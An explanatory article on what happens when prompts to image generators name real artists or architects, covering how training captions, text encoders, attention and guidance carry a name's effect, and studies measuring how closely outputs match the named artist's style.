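# Named artists and architects in prompts for image generators

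## What happens when a prompt names an artist or architect?

An image generator is an AI model that makes an image from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt can be one word or a long string of instructions about subject, lighting, material and medium. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

A named prompt is one that contains the name of a real artist, architect or designer. The user usually wants a picture that looks like that person's work, and can ask for one without consulting them. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) calls the practice both common and controversial.

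*Using Text-to-Image Generation for Architectural Design Ideation* (Paananen, Oppenlaender and Visuri, 2023) gives a typical example. In this laboratory study at the University of Oulu in Finland, 17 architecture students developed a concept for a culture centre. One student asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a "floor plan of zaha hadid wooden culture center over the estuary" and set it "in bright winter day".

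Most of the prompt comes from the exercise. The brief required a floor plan, so the prompt opens with the type of drawing. "Culture center" is the building, "wooden" the material, and "over the estuary" the setting (the brief's site was a small island with bridges to the nearby downtown). "Bright winter day" specifies the light and season, which a conventional plan cannot show. The remaining words, "zaha hadid", name an Iraqi-British architect (died 2016) known for sweeping, curved buildings, mostly in concrete, steel and glass. The student did not write what the name was for. It could mean a plan drawn the way Hadid drew or a building shaped like one of hers, and it is an odd match for "wooden". DALL-E 2 had no rule for settling these questions and could only combine what it had learned to associate with each word.

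### Where the associations come from

A generator learns from images paired with captions. For pictures from the web, the caption is often text that appeared beside the picture on the page, such as a title, a description for blind readers, or a line from a shop listing. Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download and run, learned from LAION-5B, a dataset of such pairs from the web. Ploennigs and Berger (2022), in *AI Art in Architecture*, think it very likely that DALL-E and the commercial generator Midjourney learned from similar material, though little public information was available about either.

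The generators in the early studies are mostly diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to an image until nothing of the picture remains, and the model learns to reverse that process using the image's caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt instead of a caption.

A name works because the captions in the training data contain it. If many captions pair Hadid's name with pictures of curving white roofs, the model comes to associate the two without anyone programming in a description of her architecture. Artists' works are available to learn from. Su and colleagues collected 10,767 reference images from a subset of LAION-5B for 110 artists whom Stable Diffusion users often name, or about a hundred per artist.

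Image generators produce weaker results when the captions they were trained on lack detail. Early generators struggled to put a requested subject into a picture in the style of the Polish painter Zdzisław Beksiński, which Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, attributes to Beksiński never titling his works. This observation comes from three months of regular use, not a controlled test, but it is consistent with the experience of a student in Oulu who entered the name of the local area and city, got no identifiable landmarks, and gave up on the prompt.

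Architects probably fare worse than painters in this respect. A photograph of a painting shows more or less the whole work. A building is represented in a dataset by photographs, renderings and drawings, often made by other people, and the captions may give the city or the photographer but not the architect.

A user who names an artist or architect hopes to get that person's style, meaning the features that recur across their works. These might include a painter's palette, handling of paint and favourite subjects, or an architect's preferred forms and materials and the way their buildings meet the ground. Style imitation means making a new image that shows those features without copying a particular work.

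### How people write the names

In late 2021, Oppenlaender followed people who shared their prompts on Twitter, and made 885 images. Names appeared there mainly as "style modifiers", phrases that users add to a subject to control how the picture looks. Users either credit the work to the artist, as in "by Francisco Goya", or ask for a resemblance with "in the style of". This difference in wording may matter less to the image than it does to a reader. Oppenlaender describes the same rich, detailed result from both forms with the name of Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator of fantasy scenes.

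Many users skip the connecting words. Ploennigs and Berger found that most Midjourney users write strings of terms instead of sentences, so the name is just another term, as in the Oulu prompt. Su and colleagues reprint a real Midjourney prompt that asks for a "Pisces zodiac sign as a cat alphonse mucha art style" and then adds words about realism and 3D rendering. The name of Mucha, a Czech designer of Art Nouveau posters, competes with several instructions unrelated to posters.

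Users also combine names. One prompt in Oppenlaender's paper gives 75 parts to Ralph McQuarrie, a concept artist for *Star Wars*, and 25 to Beksiński. Another asks for a lighthouse in a sea of blood "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade" (Kinkade was an American painter of glowing cottages). That prompt was the default in Disco Diffusion, an early generator, so anyone who ran it unchanged named both artists without choosing them.

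Community guides encouraged people to name artists. One widely shared template consisted of the medium, subject, artist or artists, details and image repository, in that order. *Prompting AI Art* (2023) lists "by James Gurney" next to "oil painting" as modifiers of the same kind. Oppenlaender found that people often added Rutkowski's name to improve pictures generally, sometimes without wanting his style, because pictures made with it came out detailed and well finished.

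A studio's name can be used in a prompt the same way as a person's. "Studio Ghibli", the Japanese animation company, or "Zaha Hadid Architects" stands for the work of many people, which makes it harder to say whose style the user wants. Another Oulu student asked for a "brutalist style culture center", which names a movement but no person or studio.

### Getting the style without the name

The simplest alternative to naming an artist or architect is to describe the look of their work in ordinary words. Su and colleagues think this may still work on models that respond poorly to names.

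Fine-tuning takes more effort. It involves training an existing model further on a small set of images, such as one artist's drawings. Ploennigs and Berger saw this as Stable Diffusion's great advantage for architects, since users can run the model on a local computer and add training data for new architectural concepts. Whoever fine-tunes the model chooses the images, so the artist's work need not have been prominent in the original dataset, and later prompts need not mention the artist.

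The easiest way to imitate an artist's or architect's style now is probably to upload a picture. Midjourney's *Edit Model*, a help page, explains how to make new images from up to four reference images, and the company also has a separate "style reference" feature. Someone could attach a photograph of a Hadid building and ask for a culture centre that looks like it. Oppenlaender counted "image prompts" among the common techniques of 2021, but users then had to paste in web addresses.

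Both methods complicate the evidence because researchers learn about users' habits largely from logs of submitted prompts. Ploennigs and Berger collected about 40 million prompts from Midjourney's public channels on the chat service Discord. They chose Midjourney because no other system had as many public prompts. Searching such a log for names will find "zaha hadid" but miss an uploaded photograph. Their log also covers only one company's public users. OpenAI's weekly count of images is about a hundred times the number of prompts in that log, and ChatGPT conversations are private by default.

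### Style, work, training and name

Arguments about named prompts often run together four different things. The Hadid example can illustrate all of them.

| What happens | Example | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Someone imitates a style | A generator produces a new culture centre with Hadid's kind of curves | Can a person control a manner of working, or only particular works? |
| Someone copies a work | The output is recognisably the Heydar Aliyev Center, Hadid's building in Baku | Is this image too close to that building, or to a photograph of it? |
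| A developer trains on the work | Pictures of Hadid's buildings are in the dataset | Did the developer need permission, and does it owe anyone payment? |
| Someone uses the name | A user types "zaha hadid", or a company advertises "Zaha Hadid designs in seconds" | Does the name mislead anyone about who was involved, or trade on a reputation? |

Training on an artist's pictures, copying one of them, using the artist's name and imitating the artist's style are separate acts, and a ruling on one does not settle the others. The developer chooses the training pictures before any user types a prompt, so that choice is the same whether or not anyone later asks for Hadid. A prompt with no name in it can still produce a near-copy of an existing picture. A user who adds Rutkowski's name only to get more detail may not care much about his style. If a court decided that anyone may imitate Hadid's curves,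 the developer might still have needed a licence for the photographs used in training.

The word "reproduce" belongs in the second row. A generator reproduces a work when it outputs that work or something very close to it, and memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce images from its training data. An image of a new building in Hadid's style is not a reproduction, however good the imitation.

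"Exploit" is a looser, more accusatory word, and it fits the last two rows best. A company exploits a person's work if it builds a product from that work without permission or payment, and it exploits a person's name if it uses the name to sell the product. The common complaint that generators "exploit artists' styles" could mean either of these, or that the imitation itself is wrong. Each of these three complaints has a different remedy.

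The US Copyright Office also divides the subject in its three-part study of AI. The first part covers digital replicas, which realistically but falsely depict a real individual, and the third covers training, according to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*. Digital replicas are a fifth category, which would include a fake video of Hadid speaking but not a fake Hadid building. According to the law firm Schwabe, the Office advised Congress to exclude artistic style from any new law on replicas.

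### The generators, then and now

Most of the research on prompts that name artists or architects used generators that are now several versions old. The Oulu students used DALL-E 2, Midjourney 4 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Su and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, as well as its successor SDXL, the open model PixArt-Σ and images from Midjourney.

As of December 2026, OpenAI's current generator is Images 2.6, released on 4 November, and DALL-E is gone, according to Gaurav Tiwari's *Best AI Image Generators in 2026 (Tested & Ranked)*. Google's rival is a family of models called Nano Banana, which dates from 2025 and is built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI, according to Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page. Midjourney has reached version 8.2. Dupple's *The 9 Best AI Image Generators in 2026 (Compared and Ranked)* includes smaller competitors such as FLUX 3 and Ideogram 4.6.

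Results from the older models may not carry over to the newer ones, and in one clear case they do not. Su and colleagues wanted to test two more recent open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and an earlier release of Flux, but left them out because adding an artist's name often changed the picture's style little or not at all, even in a short, simple prompt. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data.

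## How does a name change the generated image?

When a user types Alphonse Mucha's name, an image generator relies only on associations it learned from captions, because it has no entry on him to look up. Those associations shape the new image through the text encoder, the attention layers and a calculation called guidance.

### Turning the name into vectors

A generator's text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A token's vector also depends on the words around it.

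Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space. CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, so its vectors for "Mucha" may already reflect how Mucha's posters look. SDXL combines two encoders of this type, while DeepFloyd, another open generator, uses T5, according to *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024). T5 learned from text alone, so it may place "Mucha" near "Art Nouveau", but the rest of the generator has to learn what either looks like.

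Names with similar spellings can get similar vectors. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the actor Thandiwe Newton, whose name also appears as "Thandie". Only 172 training images used the first spelling, but a generator could still produce a fair likeness from it because 12,177 images used the second. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A slightly misspelt artist's name may work for the same reason.

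A name can also come too late in the prompt to affect the image. Su and colleagues discarded prompts longer than 77 tokens because SDXL could not use the whole text.

### Linking the name to parts of the picture

Each time the generator removes some noise, attention layers connect regions of the unfinished picture with tokens in the prompt. For each region, a layer calculates a score for every token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, give the standard formula, which written out in full is:

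weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ / √d)

Here qᵢ is a vector calculated from region i of the image, kⱼ is a vector calculated from token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The sum runs over every token r in the prompt. The layer then adds information from each token to region i in proportion to that token's weight.

Because the weights add up to 1, extra words can reduce a name's weight. In an invented example, the scores for one patch of sky are 2 for "lighthouse", 1 for "Mucha" and 0 for "by", which gives the name a weight of about 0.24. If the user adds "hyperrealistic" and "3D", and each also scores 1, the name's weight falls to about 0.16.

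Some layers affect style far more than others. To test this, Basu and colleagues gave most layers a prompt for an object "in the style of" a named artist, and gave a small group of neighbouring layers the same prompt with the word "painting" in place of the artist's name. If the artist's style disappeared from the picture, that small group had been supplying it.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing two neighbouring layers was enough to alter an image's style. SDXL required changes to three of the 70 layers that take in the prompt, starting at layer 45. Different layers, starting at layer 15, controlled objects in SDXL. This separation may help explain how a name can change the look of a lighthouse without changing the object itself. In DeepFloyd, the important layers varied from prompt to prompt.

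Zarei and colleagues ran a similar test on newer generators built from transformer blocks, using a list of 1,108 artists. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, withholding the name from the four most important blocks removed the style of about 80% of artists. Removing Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. Plain, abstract styles seemed to require fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones, though the researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify that pattern.

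These experiments identify the layers where a name takes effect, but they do not show that an artist's style is stored there as a separate unit. Basu and colleagues also searched only groups of adjacent layers.

### Strengthening the effect of the prompt

Attention alone often gives a picture that follows the prompt loosely. Most diffusion models therefore use a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the software sometimes replaces the caption with an empty placeholder, so one network learns to remove noise both with and without a description. To make a picture, the network estimates the noise both ways at each step and combines the two estimates:

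ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z)

In this formula:

- z is the noisy image at the current step
- c is the prompt after encoding
- ε(z, c) is the network's estimate of the noise when it has the prompt
- ε(z) is its estimate without the prompt
- w is the strength of the guidance
- ε̃(z, c) is the combined estimate, which the generator uses to remove noise

Software usually shows users a "guidance scale", which equals 1 + w. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 it is used without amplification (*On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models*, 2023). Su and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL at their default of 7.5, so w was 6.5.

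The table works through the formula for a single number in the noisy image. The estimates are invented.

| Prompt | Estimate before guidance | Calculation | Estimate after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | | |
| "a lighthouse" | 0.34 | 7.5 × 0.34 − 6.5 × 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "a lighthouse by Mucha" | 0.36 | 7.5 × 0.36 − 6.5 × 0.30 | 0.75 |

Adding the name changes the estimate by 0.02 before guidance and by 0.15 after it, which is 7.5 times as much. Guidance multiplies the effect of every word in the prompt in the same way, including names. The final picture does not change by exactly 7.5 times as much, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

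Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual images but made the set of images less diverse. For a prompt that names an artist, that could mean more pictures resembling the artist's most typical work and fewer resembling the rest.

### How many pictures a name needs

A generator can imitate a named artist only if its training data connected the name to enough pictures. Verma and colleagues call the minimum number the "imitation threshold". To find it, they compared artists who appeared different numbers of times in Stable Diffusion's training data. A more direct test would require training the same generator many times with different numbers of an artist's images, which they estimate could cost $10 million for one artist.

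The researchers took two sets of 400 art styles, one classical and one modern, and searched the training images' captions for each name. A caption can mention an artist without the picture showing their work, so they used software to compare each picture with up to ten reference images and remove the pictures that did not match. They then generated 1,000 images per name and measured how closely their style matched the training images. They ordered the names from rarest to most common and used a statistical test to find where similarity jumped.

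| Generator | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 images | 198 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 images | 241 images |

These numbers are small compared with the 213,000 images the researchers counted for Van Gogh. One art expert rated generated images for 20 artists, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold 95% of the time.

The paper's summary gives a range of 200 to 600 images for faces and art together, and the paper concludes that models cannot imitate anything with fewer than 200. This conflicts with its own figure of 112 for classical styles. None of these numbers is a firm threshold for a particular artist, because each is an estimate for a whole group and the method assumes that the model learns equally well from every picture of an artist's work.

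Some training images are clearly more useful than others. Cacee Cobb, a celebrity in the study's other half, appeared in 706 training images but was alone in only six of them, and the generator produced a poor likeness. Verma and colleagues suspect that crowded pictures make it harder for the generator to connect a name with the right part of the image. That could be a further disadvantage for architects, because photographs of their buildings often include buildings by other people, but the study did not test architects.

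Some artists seemed to be exceptions to the threshold. Gustav Adolf Mossa, a French Symbolist, had only 19 images under his full name but 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. Counting an artist's images in a dataset therefore requires searching for every version of the name.

### Names the model has not learned

A generator always returns a picture, even if the prompt contains a name it has no useful associations with. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what Midjourney does in that case. They wrote 130 short prompts they expected to be unfamiliar to it, including made-up personal names such as "Kirk Kirkson", and generated four images from each with version 6.1.

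Researchers identified ten "default images" that unrelated prompts kept producing, among them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. A user who typed only an obscure painter's name might get one of these and mistake it for the painter's work.

In longer prompts, however, Midjourney made a picture from the words it had learned, and the unfamiliar term had little visible effect. The same probably happens with most unfamiliar artists' names, since users generally add a subject and other instructions.

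Users may not notice when a name has no effect on the image. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 survey participants a prompt asking for a woman with a raven on her head, alongside an image generated with the nonsense word "Greagoft" in place of "raven". Participants rated their satisfaction with the image at 4.9 out of 7 on average. A missing style is arguably harder to spot than a missing raven, so some users may credit a name with an effect it didn't have.

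The researchers also looked for default images among 757,728 pictures from Midjourney's public channels and identified just under 5% as candidates. They included only prompts of up to 25 characters, so the share across all of Midjourney is likely to be lower.

### The same picture with and without a name

The best way to isolate a name's effect is to generate an image twice, changing only the name. In July 2025, Su and colleagues built a collection of 1.95 million images using the names of 110 artists. They compared images made with the same prompt apart from the name and the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise.

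The researchers used simple prompts of the form "A picture of [subject] in the style of [artist]". They took the complex prompts from real Midjourney users and replaced the original artist's name with one of the 110 names. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the paired images were. A higher score means that the name changed the image less.

| Generator | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
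| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| SDXL | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 |

In all three generators, the name changed the picture less when the prompt was complex. Competition for attention among the words in the prompt probably explains some of this. Another reason is that many complex prompts already specify a style, such as "hyper realistic", so the image has a strong style even without the name.

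Each added name changed the image less than the one before. With simple prompts in SDXL, the similarity was 0.571 between images made with no name and one name, 0.711 between one and two names, and 0.782 between two and three. For complex prompts, the figures were 0.738, 0.811 and 0.866.

CLIP similarity is a rough measure because it responds to subject matter as well as style. Part of the change could also come from a shift from photograph to painting that almost any artist's name would cause. That shift cannot explain all of the change, because software could often identify the named artist from the image.

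PixArt-Σ's weaker response to names may come partly from its lower guidance scale, since guidance multiplies the effect of a name. Su and colleagues used each generator's default settings, which set the scale to 4.5 for PixArt-Σ and 7.5 for the other two.

### Why names do less in some newer models

Su and colleagues left two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, out of their main analysis. In the examples they published from these models, most pictures stayed photorealistic whichever artist the prompt named. They did not calculate similarity scores for either model, so their conclusion that the names had "little to no effect" is a judgement by eye.

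A second study makes the result less clear for Stable Diffusion 3.5. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) prompted the same two generators, and a third called F-Lite, to imitate 128 painters. They then asked six vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, whether each image was a real painting by the named artist. They repeated the question with the name of another painter chosen at random.

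For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, five of the six models answered "yes" much more often for the painter named in the prompt than for a random painter. For images from FLUX.1-dev and F-Lite, the models mostly answered "no", and the gap was smaller.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 can produce images that pass for a named painter's work, at least when other AI models judge them. But the prompts for these images also described one of the painter's real pictures in detail. A description of a samurai in battle may produce something like a Utagawa Kuniyoshi print even if the prompt doesn't name him. The prompts also asked for something resembling "a painting", whereas Su and colleagues' simple test asked for "a picture", which a newer model may treat as a request for a photograph.

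There are several possible reasons for the weaker response, and the evidence does not settle which is right.

Su and colleagues suggest **filtered data** as the explanation. If developers had removed the work of living artists in particular, old masters' names should still work and living artists' names should not. Neither study reports results for these models in a way that tests this. If a description can still produce the style, the training data probably included the pictures or similar ones, and the connection to the name is missing.

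**Machine-written captions.** A developer can replace captions from the web with more detailed ones written by a vision-language model. These describe what is in the picture but may leave out who made it. Results from Fu and colleagues make this omission plausible, because none of their six models identified the *Mona Lisa* or Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* as genuine. A model that cannot identify Klimt's most famous painting is unlikely to put "Klimt" in a caption. PixArt's developers relied heavily on machine-written captions, and names had less effect in PixArt-Σ than in the two Stable Diffusion models. This explanation fits the evidence best, but the evidence is indirect.

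**Different text encoders.** Verma and colleagues suspect that a change of encoder raised the imitation threshold in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The version 1 models they checked all used the same encoder and had almost the same threshold for politicians' faces. However, version 2.1 also had a larger training set, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. Names can also work with a T5 encoder. Zarei and colleagues used artists' names to produce many of their styles in PixArt-α, which has one.

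Su and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 at a guidance scale of 7.0, close to the setting for SDXL, so weak guidance is not a good explanation for its results. Training one model twice on the same pictures, once with artists' names in the captions and once without, would be a much better test than comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

### Famous names in current models

Very famous names still have a strong effect. *Beyond Starry Night* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent open models, including FLUX.2 Klein and Qwen-Image, with 1,000 ordinary scenes in the style of Van Gogh and 1,000 in the style of the Chinese ink painter Qi Baishi. Three people checked each picture for features not requested in the prompt.

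About 55% of the Van Gogh images had a swirling sky like that in *The Starry Night*, and 17% had cypress trees. About half used a strong blue and yellow palette regardless of the scene. Among the Qi Baishi images, 45% had a generic ink-painting background, such as mountains, pines or mist. A name can therefore add objects to a picture as well as change how it looks, and these additions come from a narrow selection of the artist's work.

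The researchers also tested two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 (an earlier release than Images 2.6) and Google's Nano Banana Pro. This test used 358 Van Gogh prompts. At least one unrequested feature appeared in 77% of GPT-Image-2's images and 70% of Nano Banana Pro's, compared with 48% to 57% for the open models. Swirling skies were much rarer than in the first test, appearing in 14% to 27% of the open models' images. This may be because the main experiments used longer instructions, which told the models not to replace the subject.

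Many people now use image generators through a system that rewrites their prompt first. The system may keep the name, drop it or replace it with a description, and the user often cannot see which. A company may also block names, and users would find it hard to tell a blocked name from one the model never learned.

Xing and colleagues tested rewriting by having Anthropic's Claude expand the prompts. The rate of unrequested Van Gogh features rose from 70% to 77% with Nano Banana Pro and barely changed with GPT-Image-2. Another rewriting system, GenArtist, reduced the rates to 59% and 71%, respectively. The researchers' own system, which plans the picture in terms of specific visual features and checks the results, reduced the rate to 52% with the closed models.

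Van Gogh and Qi Baishi are not typical of the people users name. The number of Van Gogh training images was more than a thousand times the threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated for classical styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A current model's response to his name is poor evidence of how it would respond to the name of a living illustrator with a few hundred pictures online.

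## How closely do the images match the named artist's work?

A name can change a picture a great deal without making it look like the named artist's work, so researchers have to compare the picture with the artist's real works. Su and colleagues averaged the CLIP vectors of each artist's real pictures and measured how close the generated images came to that average. With simple prompts, the mean similarity was 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.57 for SDXL and 0.52 for PixArt-Σ. These scores rank the three generators, but they don't show whether a picture that scores 0.59 looks much like the artist's work.

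### How researchers measure style

CLIP similarity scores reflect subject matter as well as style, so two paintings of sunflowers can score high even if their brushwork is very different.

Style descriptors are models trained to respond to an image's style. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a widely used one, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD). CSD was trained on LAION-Styles, a dataset that links images to the artists who made them. Like CLIP, it turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is the style score.

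Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether a high CSD score is evidence of one particular artist's style. Frochte collected 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists and calculated a "discrimination gap" for each artist k:

gap(k) = m(k, k) − max m(k, j), taken over every other artist j

Here m(k, k) is the median similarity between different works by artist k, and m(k, j) is the median similarity between works by k and works by j. A negative gap means that some other artist's works are closer to k's than k's own works are to each other. The Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan's works have a median similarity of 0.289 to each other and 0.319 to those of Ivan Shishkin, who painted similar forests, so Levitan's gap is −0.030.

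The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. Only three of these gaps stay clearly below zero after allowing for sampling error, so Frochte treats the overall rate, rather than the individual cases, as the finding. CSD similarity also varies with technique, such as oil or etching. Two works by the same artist had an average similarity of 0.496 if they shared a technique and 0.366 if they did not.

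A classifier picks the artist from a fixed list, so its success depends on who else is on the list. Su and colleagues tested several kinds of software on 100 artists, and none got more than 91% of images right in any test. Adding one generator's images to the training set did not help the software recognise artists in another generator's images. A classifier trained on SDXL's images may therefore learn SDXL's version of Mucha's style rather than the style of Mucha's own work.

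Human judges can assess the whole picture, but few people know the work of hundreds of artists, and judges often disagree. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, asked online workers whether a descriptive tag, such as a colour scheme or a type of brushwork, fitted a painting. The three workers judging each image all gave the same answer for only 51% of 1,000 images. *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) limited its harder judging task to the research group, colleagues in a fine-arts department and some of their students. The researchers had considered using CLIP instead, but were unsure it could capture style or historical period.

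Automatic scores agree only weakly with people's ratings. *StyleJudge* (2026) compared several measures with 878 human ratings of style transfer, which repaints an existing picture in another style. Its own measure had the strongest positive correlation with the ratings, at 0.29 for styles it had already seen and 0.38 for new ones (1 would be perfect agreement). One established measure, LPIPS, had a negative correlation.

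### Why one study found 81% and another 20%

Two early studies of Stable Diffusion seem to contradict each other. Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) matched 81.0% of imitations to the right artist in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, but Moayeri and colleagues found a recognisable style for only about 20% of artists.

Casper and colleagues chose 70 living artists who published or sold their work, had a presence on Instagram, DeviantArt and ArtStation, and had more than 100 images each in the training data. They generated an image for each artist and had CLIP choose the best label for it from the 70 artists' names and three generic labels such as "Digital Artwork". They ran the test ten times. Random guessing would have been right 1.4% of the time.

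Moayeri and colleagues built a tool called ArtSavant from about 91,000 paintings on the website WikiArt. They trained its main classifier to recognise 372 artists from their real works. The classifier names an artist for each picture in a set, and the set counts as a match only if at least half of those names are correct. It recognised 89.3% of the artists from real paintings that were not in its training data.

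| | Casper and colleagues | Moayeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Artists | 70 living artists who publish or sell work | 372 artists with at least 100 works on WikiArt |
| Generators | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, OpenJourney |
| Prompt | "Artwork from" and the artist's name | Title of a real work and the artist's name |
| Basis for the match | The artists' names, as CLIP encodes them | The artists' real paintings |
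| Result | 81.0% of images matched | 20.2% of artists matched |

The difference is only partly due to one percentage being a share of images and the other a share of artists. In the ArtSavant test, an average of 25.9% of an artist's generated images were attributed to the right artist, compared with 72.8% of real paintings. The number of artists on the list also explains little of the difference. When Casper and colleagues repeated their test with the 250 artists who had the most images in the training data, CLIP was right 81.2% of the time.

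The choice of artists probably matters more. All of Casper and colleagues' artists were well represented in the training data. An artist can have 100 works on WikiArt and still be named much less often in the training captions. WikiArt also includes many painters with similar styles. The classifier could not recognise even the real works of the Venetian painter Palma il Giovane, because they differ so little from those of other Italian Renaissance painters.

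Fame made a close match more likely but was not essential. For 16 artists, at least 75% of the generated images were attributed to the artist named in the prompt. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but also Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, who are less famous and, as Moayeri and colleagues note, were still alive.

Casper and colleagues' judge also had an advantage because it used CLIP to encode the artists' names, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP wrongly associated an illustrator with dragons, the generator might draw dragons and the judge would count that as a success. A control with 70 randomly generated names gives some evidence of this effect. CLIP matched 8.6% of the images to the right name, about six times the rate for guessing, although the names presumably belonged to no artist. That is still far below the 81% for the real artists,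 so the shared encoder cannot explain most of the result.

In a second test, Casper and colleagues compared one real picture by each artist with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist. But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, an average of 16 out of 70 still passed, far too many for a reliable test. The ten imitations of an artist probably resemble one another, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

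The two results are compatible. Stable Diffusion's images often had enough of an artist's look to identify the artist from a list of fairly different ones, but they much less often passed for that artist's work among hundreds of painters. Similarly, ArtSavant's second method, which compares combinations of descriptive tags, ranked the right artist first for 13% of artists but in the top ten for 52%.

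### Tests of current generators

The generators in those two studies date from 2022. Frochte tested four recent ones, Seedream 5.5, FLUX 3, Kling 3 Omni and Nano Banana 2, with four artists with a clearly positive gap and four with a negative one. Each prompt named the artist and described the technique and subject of a real work. Frochte then used CSD to compare each image with the works of all 89 artists.

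| Artists | Real works matched to the right artist | Generated images matched to the right artist |
|---|---|---|
| Goya, Sharaku, Hals, Grimshaw (positive gap) | 23 of 24 | 88 of 95 |
| Levitan, Zurbarán, Kyōsai, Doré (negative gap) | 2 of 24 | 1 of 92 |

CSD failed to match most of Levitan's real paintings to him, so the last column doesn't show whether current generators can imitate him. It assigned 19 of the 24 Levitan imitations to Shishkin, who painted in the same tradition.

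Even a high match rate is weak evidence of a name's effect unless researchers also run the prompts without the name. Frochte repeated the Goya prompts with three of the generators, leaving out Goya's name and keeping only the technique and subject. All 18 images still matched Goya best. His works in the collection are all etchings, and few of the other artists are represented mainly by prints, so CSD matches almost any etching to Goya. The name did make a difference for Frans Hals, a Dutch portrait painter, as 16 of 18 images matched his work with the name and 10 of 18 without it.

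Xing and colleagues asked 15 people from art-related graduate programmes, including five they classed as experts, to rank unlabelled images from five systems. The researchers' own system, Atelier, came first most often, in 42% of the non-experts' rankings and 41% of the experts'. GPT-Image-2 came second with both groups. FLUX.2 Klein usually came last, particularly among the experts, who ranked it last 74% of the time. These rankings only compare the systems with one another, so even the top-ranked image may be a poor match for the artist's work.

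The same researchers trained a classifier to distinguish small patches of real Van Gogh paintings from patches of generated imitations and of paintings by his contemporaries. It classified 91.65% of 1,485 test patches correctly. A version for Qi Baishi classified 93.54% of 480 patches correctly, compared with the 67% it would have scored by always answering "not real". An imitation that most people would recognise as "a Van Gogh" can evidently still differ from his paintings in detail, though some of those differences may be digital traces unrelated to style.

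None of these studies asked people to compare current generators' images with the real work of a large group of living artists, which would be the most useful test for the dispute over named prompts. None included architects.

### Famous motifs in place of style

A picture can be recognisable as "Van Gogh" because it has a swirling night sky, even if nothing else about it resembles his work. Xing and colleagues call this "canonical shortcutting". In their test of 358 Van Gogh prompts, the features that the prompts hadn't asked for varied by generator. They counted a feature only if at least two of three annotators saw it.

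| Unrequested feature | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling sky | 16% | 20% | 14–27% |
| Blue and yellow palette | 14% | 15% | 5–13% |
| Thick, heavy paint | 30% | 32% | 25–32% |
| Cypress trees | 34% | 20% | 8–9% |

Thick paint is arguably part of Van Gogh's style, and the researchers objected to it where it did not suit the period or scene. Adding cypresses is harder to defend because it puts another object in the picture. With 80 Qi Baishi prompts, GPT-Image-2 added unrequested calligraphy to 54% of images, and Nano Banana Pro added a generic ink-painting background to 51%.

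Images prompted with Van Gogh's name also seem to match one part of his career better than others. Xing and colleagues asked for pictures in the style of four periods and compared them with real paintings from each, using a distance measure designed to separate style from subject. All six generators came closest for Saint-Rémy, where he painted *The Starry Night*, and were furthest off for Paris. GPT-Image-2's distance was 69.3 for Saint-Rémy and 84.2 for Paris. The comparison is rough because his Paris paintings may vary more.

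Systems that rewrite the prompt before generating the image had a different problem. They often replaced modern things with older ones, so a highway became a country road and an airport gained stone arches.

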